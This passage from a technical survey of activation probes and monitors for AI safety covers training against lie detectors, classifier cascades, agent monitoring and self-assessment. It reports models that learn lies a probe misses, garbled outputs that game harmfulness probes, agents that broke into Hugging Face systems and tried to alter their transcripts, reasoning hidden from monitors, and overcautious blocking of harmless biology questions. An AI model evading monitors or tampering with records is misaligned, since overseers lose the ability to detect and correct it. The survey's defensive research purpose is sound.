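This exceeds the reward for the truth only if p is below one-third. A model that couldn't tell which lies the probe would catch should therefore become honest even if the probe is mediocre.

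Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each question and a separate reward model scores them. The probe had labelled stored answers using the original model's activations, and the reward model was trained on those labels. When the probe's true-positive rate was below about 70 per cent, the trained model lied in more than 85 per cent of its answers, having learned to tell the kinds of lie that the probe missed. The probe never read the trained model's activations, so the model must have evaded it through wording.

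The model trained with DPO lied less than 25 per cent of the time at realistic true-positive rates. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, so the model cannot try out new lies and see which ones succeed. The table shows results for three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
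| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The third condition was how far the model could move from its starting point. GRPO maximises

reward − β × KL

where KL measures how much the model's output probabilities differ from those of a reference model, and β sets the penalty for differing. With a true-positive rate of about 70 per cent and β below 0.05, around 90 per cent of the answers were undetected lies. As β increased, the share fell towards zero. At very low values, the answers all followed one odd template that began with the words "Responding with caution". With a true-positive rate of about 91 per cent, β made much less difference.

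These two true-positive rates came from the same probe at different thresholds. The rate was 91 per cent when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of truthful answers, and about 70 per cent when it allowed them on 0.1 per cent. Each alarm sends an answer to an expensive human reviewer, so the stricter threshold saves money, but it also makes evasion more likely.

Many of the lies from the model trained with the 57 per cent detector scored just below the threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them, but it would also have raised more false alarms. This is a good reason to look at the whole distribution of scores after training, not only the number of alarms.

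Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector true-positive rate above 90 per cent, methods such as DPO that limit exploration, a strong penalty for moving away from a trusted honest model, and separate monitoring that isn't used for labelling. The exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other models. When they replaced the ordinary reward model with a more accurate one, the trained model generally lied more at the same true-positive rate, so better training methods may require better detectors.

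The two experiments also differ in the reward a model could get by evading the probe. Cundy and Gleave deliberately rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth. Prasad and colleagues rewarded good corrections and retractions, so a model that didn't know the right fact could still get a reward by retracting the claim. This reward for retracting resembles the credit for stopping in Gans and Holden's theory, and it may explain the favourable result as much as the frozen copy does.

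*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) reports other experiments that produced models whose activations no longer reveal the behaviour to a probe. But it also reports that a detector penalty combined with a strong enough KL penalty can keep a model honest, which agrees with Cundy and Gleave's result.

### Updating the probe during training

If a model evades a fixed probe, the developer can keep retraining the probe as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this with a much more direct form of pressure. The probes read the activations of the model in training, and the training adjusts the model's weights to lower the score at every token. For a single linear probe, the penalty on each token is

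max(0, 1 + w·h + b)

A token with a sum of 2.2 gets a penalty of 3.2, and a token with a sum of −1 or less gets none. A KL penalty limits other changes to the model.

With fixed probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models kept answering harmful requests, and their average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. All four premises held with these fixed probes. When the researchers instead updated the probes after every change to the model, harmfulness fell substantially and general abilities stayed close to their original level.

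The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty and measured how often it avoided contradicting its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several. They chose the model version that scored best on the same 100 questions, which slightly inflates the gains but can't explain a rise of 0.28. Probe design may also affect resistance to evasion. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which standard linear probes were vulnerable to evasion, while probes with attention or maximum pooling resisted it.

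A model can get a low probe score without giving a good answer. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one trained model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers to harmful requests were garbled, and at most 1 per cent were explicit refusals. The answers in the honesty experiment stayed coherent.

After training the models against updated probes, the researchers fitted new linear probes from scratch. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, within 0.03 of the original models in every case. New probes could also detect harmfulness after training against fixed probes, so that training had defeated a particular probe without making harmfulness undetectable to all probes. The AUROC figures come from stored examples like those used to train the probes, and harmful answers that the trained model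 generates could be harder to detect.

### Whether to use probe scores in training

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with activation probes. OpenAI says it keeps monitoring results out of individual training rewards so that models have no incentive to hide misbehaviour from the monitors. This cautious policy gives up an easy source of feedback to protect the monitors from direct training pressure. It still allows indirect uses, such as repairing a task that sets off many alarms.

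A probe can stop working even when it isn't part of the reward. In the blog post *The Probe Went Silent*, bigsnarfdude (2026) highlights a control run from *The Obfuscation Atlas* that had no detector penalty. In that run, training on a coding task lowered the AUROC of deception probes on other subjects from 0.991 to 0.376. Developers therefore need to retest probes after any substantial training, as Shire and Kim's results on model updates also suggest.

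The opposing policy is to train on some probes and keep others for testing. Cundy and Gleave recommend such separate monitoring, and Goodfire describes interpretability as a possible "test set" for a model's behaviour. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), objects to a common view that such training is "the most forbidden technique". He doesn't know whether using the technique on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a clear mistake not to find out. He expects it to be difficult to add to the systems that train those models, so he sees little immediate risk or benefit.

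Keeping a second probe for testing helps only if it fails on different cases from the probe used in training. Suppose a trained model tells 100 lies and the training probe now catches ten. A test probe with a true-positive rate of 80 per cent would catch about 80 if its errors were unrelated to the training probe's, but perhaps only ten if it had learned the same cue. Training the two probes on different examples, with labels from different sources, should make shared errors less likely. The developer also has to avoid repeatedly using the test probe's score to choose between model versions, because that would gradually turn the score into a training signal.

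When a probe is used to guard against serious harm, not training the model against it is the better default, since a failure could go unnoticed and the experiments that favour such training have covered only a few fairly small models. Training against a probe is easier to justify for problems such as invented facts, where people or a search engine can check a sample of answers without relying on a probe.

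## Reports from companies that run probes in deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far used small open models and public test sets. A company that runs a probe on its own service can measure how often the gate fires and how much compute it uses across millions of real requests. But it usually doesn't know which requests were harmful, and it has commercial reasons to publish its better numbers. Google DeepMind has disclosed that it uses probes in Gemini but hasn't given error rates from live traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI have described how probes fit into larger systems.

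### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Constitutional Classifiers stop Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two stages:

1. A linear probe reads the activations of Sonnet 4.5 and scores the exchange continuously as the model writes.
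2. If the score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two classifiers' sums (the values before the sigmoid) and refuses if the result is high enough.

combined sum = 0.55 × probe's sum + 0.45 × classifier's sum

The second classifier reads the request and the answer together. An older version judged answers separately from requests, and attackers got past it by having the model write in code words that looked harmless without the request.

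Cunningham and colleagues tested a similar probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1 per cent of ordinary chats. A probe that read every layer let through about 1.4 per cent of the attacks, almost matching the Haiku classifier. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason to have it pass cases on instead of refusing them.

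Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two language-model classifiers. The probe's ranking of the attacks was less similar to the Haiku classifier's than the second language model's was, so its mistakes overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for the average on the test data, which slightly overstates the combination's performance, but equal weights did nearly as well.

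### Training the score to rise only when the text becomes harmful

Like Ant Group with its medical probes, Cunningham and colleagues had training labels for whole exchanges but needed the probe to score unfinished answers. If half of the answers that begin with the same harmless paragraph later turn dangerous, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout that paragraph.

They made two changes. The first was to average the probe's sum over the latest 16 tokens:

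z(t) = average of w·h + b over tokens t−15 to t

The second, much like Ant Group's method, was to give each position in the text a weight that grows with this average:

weight(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z)

loss = Σ weight(t) × penalty(t)

The penalty is the usual one for logistic regression, calculated from z(t).

Suppose a harmful answer has 100 positions, of which 90 come before the harm and each have an average of −4, and ten are harmful and each have an average of 2. With equal weights, the harmless opening would account for 90 per cent of the training signal. With these weights it accounts for about 2 per cent, so the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless answer where 99 positions each have an average of −4 and one has an average of 2, that one position gets 80 per cent of the weight, so training strongly penalises the false alarm.

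The averaging protects against isolated spikes, as the ten-token windows do in Google DeepMind's probes. In tests, each change alone reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. While the model runs, the software uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing one number instead of 16.

### Computing cost, refusals and attacks

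The table compares four systems Cunningham and colleagues tested. The exchange classifier is a single language model that reads everything. The two-stage cascade uses a small language model in place of the final system's probe. Compute is relative to the previous generation. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

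| System | Compute | Traffic refused | Red-team attempts | Serious vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The earlier formula for the compute a cascade uses, c + f·k, accounts for the final system's low compute almost exactly. In the two-stage cascade, the first model used about 77 per cent of the compute. The second stage read about 10 per cent of traffic and used the rest, or 6.4 on the table's scale. With the probe, the first stage uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5 per cent of traffic instead of 10, so the second stage should use 6.4 × 0.55, or 3.5. The original Constitutional Classifiers added 23 per cent to the compute needed to run the model. If that also holds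 for the previous generation in the table, the final system adds about 0.8 per cent.

The traffic figures come from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real requests without controlling the answers. Of every 100,000 queries, the probe would have sent about 5,500 to the second stage, and the system would have refused 50. Cunningham and colleagues compare this refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with 0.38 per cent for the original classifiers. However, their own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073 per cent, and the two intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. The probe's clear benefit was therefore saving compute rather than reducing refusals.

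The refusal rate also differs from the false-positive rate because it includes correct refusals. If one query in 10,000 were a real attack, at most ten of the 50 refusals could be correct, so the precision would be 20 per cent or lower. If attacks were more common, most of the refusals might be correct. People would have to label the flagged queries to measure the precision. Still, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05 per cent, far lower than in most academic tests of refusal gates.

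The red-team results are good but don't show that the final system is the most secure of the four. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions. But if the final system were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, red-teamers would find an average of 1.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about half the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the rewards and questions changed between rounds.

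The results also depend on who is attacking. Experts working outside the reward programme did find universal attacks on the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Such tools have since improved. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find as many weaknesses in its weapons classifiers as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October, ahead of schedule. The number of hours people spend attacking a system is therefore becoming a weaker guide to how long it would resist a well-equipped attacker.

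### What the gates in Claude Fable 5 do

It is unclear whether a probe still does the first screening in Anthropic's newer models. The launch announcement for Claude Fable 5, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, describes the model's classifiers as "separate AI systems". The actions these classifiers trigger are public and are examples of how a company chooses an action and a threshold.

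When a classifier detects a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The software tells the user when this happens. A false alarm therefore usually means a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer. This lowers the harm C in the earlier rule, p > C/(B + C), and justifies a lower threshold.

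Anthropic set a low threshold for intervening. Its post on its cybersecurity classifiers describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but are blocked anyway, and says this margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In biology, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked, which is close to an always-on intervention for a whole subject. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, although Fable 5 later answered it normally.

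At launch, Anthropic also had a hidden gate to detect when people were using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models. According to Anthropic's announcement, as quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, when it detected this use, it changed the prompt, applied steering vectors or made small additions to the model's weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. This is a rare public example of gated steering in a commercial product, but it was meant to make the model less effective at the task.

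Users objected strongly to receiving worse answers without being told, and Understanding AI reports that Anthropic quickly replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Hiding an intervention gives attackers less information about what triggered the gate, but it also prevents honest users from noticing and reporting false alarms, so the company loses one of its best sources of information about errors.

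### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI uses probes to monitor AI agents in its internal traffic, mainly to catch unauthorised actions. The system it described in October 2026 starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond to the most serious cases, ideally before an incident escalates.

OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming. Results for a later layer, or for the whole system, don't measure the probes' own performance. If the probes forward 80 per cent of incidents and the later layers recognise 90 per cent of those, the whole system catches 72 per cent. A test that sends recorded incidents straight to the later layers would give 90 per cent, because it leaves out the incidents the probes would have missed.

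The probes don't have to catch everything, since OpenAI has other defences. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also lists isolated environments for models under development, alignment tests before internal use, and safeguards that block requests from the public. But if probes are used to select what the reviewer reads, someone has to measure how much they miss.

### Estimating misses from a random sample

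One way to find out is to send the reviewer a random sample of unflagged activity as well. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and the probes flag 20,000. The reviewer reads all of these and a random 5 per cent of the other 980,000, which is 49,000 tasks. Then

estimated misses = problems found in the sample / share sampled

If the reviewer finds 400 problems among the flagged tasks and six in the sample, the probes missed an estimated 120 (6/0.05), and their true-positive rate is about 77 per cent (400/520). This estimate is rough because it relies on only six cases in the sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true-positive rate runs from about 60 to 90 per cent. Even a sample with no problems would be compatible with up to about 60 misses a day. Pooling several weeks of samples narrows the range, as long as the probes and the agents stay the same during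 that time.

The sample also makes evading the probes a less reliable way for an agent to avoid review. A single violation that the probes miss has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the reviewer, and an agent that commits 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance of having at least one reviewed.

The reviewer's errors can make the estimate too high or too low. If it recognises only 80 per cent of the problems it reads, the six cases correspond to 150 misses instead of 120. If it tends to miss the same problems as the probes, the estimate will be too low by an unknown amount. False alarms can distort the estimate even more, because nearly everything in the sample is harmless. A reviewer that wrongly flags one harmless task in 10,000 would produce about five false alarms in a sample of 49,000, which could account for almost all of the six cases. People should therefore check every problem the reviewer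 finds, which is practical because there will be few of them.

Random sampling also adds to the reviewer's workload, and in this example the sample makes up 71 per cent of what the reviewer reads. A 1 per cent sample would cut the total from 69,000 tasks a day to about 30,000, but it would take five times as long to collect the same number of missed cases.

The sample must also include traffic that bypasses the gate. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody could have found the gap from statistics on how often the classifiers fired.

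Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent in this period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and the remaining 62 came from other use. This suggests the damage was limited, although Sonnet 5 may have missed some cases. A random sample of the platforms' raw transcripts could have exposed the missing safeguard within days.

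### Goodfire's monitors for open models

Goodfire's reward-hacking probes are designed for companies that train or run open models. The detection results described earlier are Goodfire's own and come from agents working on benchmarks, not from a customer's service. Goodfire says it is still researching how much acting on the probes' alarms would reduce cheating.

Goodfire's argument for probes rests partly on scale. It cites an investigation of cybersecurity incidents at Anthropic that involved 481 million transcripts, and calls using a second language model to judge outputs slow and prohibitively expensive. At 2,000 tokens each, the transcripts would contain about a trillion tokens, and a model that cost $1 per million tokens could read them for about $1 million. That is expensive but possible for a large company, though agents' transcripts can be hundreds of times longer and continuous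 monitoring would repeat the expense. Probes are cheap to run, but following up their alarms still costs money, and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would produce 4.8 million false alarms on the same transcripts.

Goodfire also argues that what agents write can mislead a monitor. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire says that models involved tried to alter their own transcripts to hide what they had done. A separate model that read only the altered transcripts could miss the break-in. A probe that ran during the incident would already have recorded its scores.

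### Letting the model judge its own conversation

Anthropic has also deployed an alternative to the probe, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The system adds a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

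The method needs little extra computation because the software keeps the results of processing the conversation in memory, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* that the method adds less than 2 per cent. That is far more than a linear probe needs, but not much more than the estimated 0.8 per cent for the complete probe cascade.

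At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out harm that both missed. Missed harm is a particular concern because, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained the self-assessments on examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose blind spots they may have inherited.

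If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a detector with these rates would have a precision of about 7 per cent. Anthropic deals with this by grouping the flags by organisation each night and sending accounts with several serious flags to its safety team. If an account had 100 harmless conversations a day and the errors were independent, it would get five or more false flags on about 0.4 per cent of days. An account with 20 harmful conversations among its 100 would average about 16 flags a day. Real errors are less independent because, for example, a security company's staff may all ask questions that sound dangerous.

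Self-assessment may also handle new kinds of misuse better than a probe trained for one purpose. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category barely fell. 凤凰网 also reports that detection rose from about 16 per cent with the smallest of four models to 96 per cent with the largest, at the same false-positive rate. Since June 2026, the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other tools had missed, including more than 100,000 serious violations by one customer that involved child abuse.

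Claude's assessments are much less effective for blocking attacks in real time. Claude makes them after it has answered, so they can't stop an answer partway through as a probe can. When Anthropic tested this use, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79 to 54 per cent, because they could see what had triggered a block and try again. Anthropic therefore uses the assessments for later review, where attackers get no immediate feedback.

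O'Shei (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. If an attacker has persuaded Claude to help, Claude may not recognise the request as harmful a moment later, whereas a separate classifier hasn't been persuaded. A probe is only partly independent, because it reads activations that the attacker's text has influenced, but its weights are fixed and it doesn't rely on the model to report honestly. O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessments and external controls, which seems sensible because they can fail in different ways.

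### Anthropic's reasons for reading activations

Anthropic is investing in monitors that read activations, even though self-assessment works well for many kinds of misuse. Its interpretability team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One of the team's priorities is detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

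The main reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, monitors that read only text will miss more. Self-assessment has the same weakness, because a model that conceals something in its answer could also conceal it in its assessment.

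Lindsey also points to real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating them often requires knowing what the model was representing when it acted, and its activations may reveal this even if its explanation doesn't. These are good reasons to develop probes further, but they don't show that current probes can detect such behaviour reliably. Even when a model reasons silently, a probe works only if the model represents the problem in a form the probe has learned to recognise.

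### Measuring the effect of a live gate

Neither a shadow deployment nor a test on recorded conversations can show whether intervening helps. Once the interventions are live, the company no longer sees what the model would have written without them. Fewer harmful answers after launch could be due to the interventions, a new model or attackers moving elsewhere.

A company could run a randomised trial of a mild action, such as a warning or a document search. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day and the gate fires on 0.05 per cent of them, or 5,000. The software applies the action to a random 4,500 and leaves the other 500 unchanged. If 20 per cent of answers are bad with the action and 30 per cent are bad without it, the difference is nearly five times its standard error, so one day's traffic is enough to detect it.

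For requests about weapons, turning off the safeguard for some users would be irresponsible. The company could instead let the model finish the answer, withhold it from the user and have it graded. That would show what a refusal prevented on that request, but not what the user did next. A blocked attacker can rephrase the request and try again, so the trial should also assign each account to one version of the safeguard and track all of the account's requests over several days.
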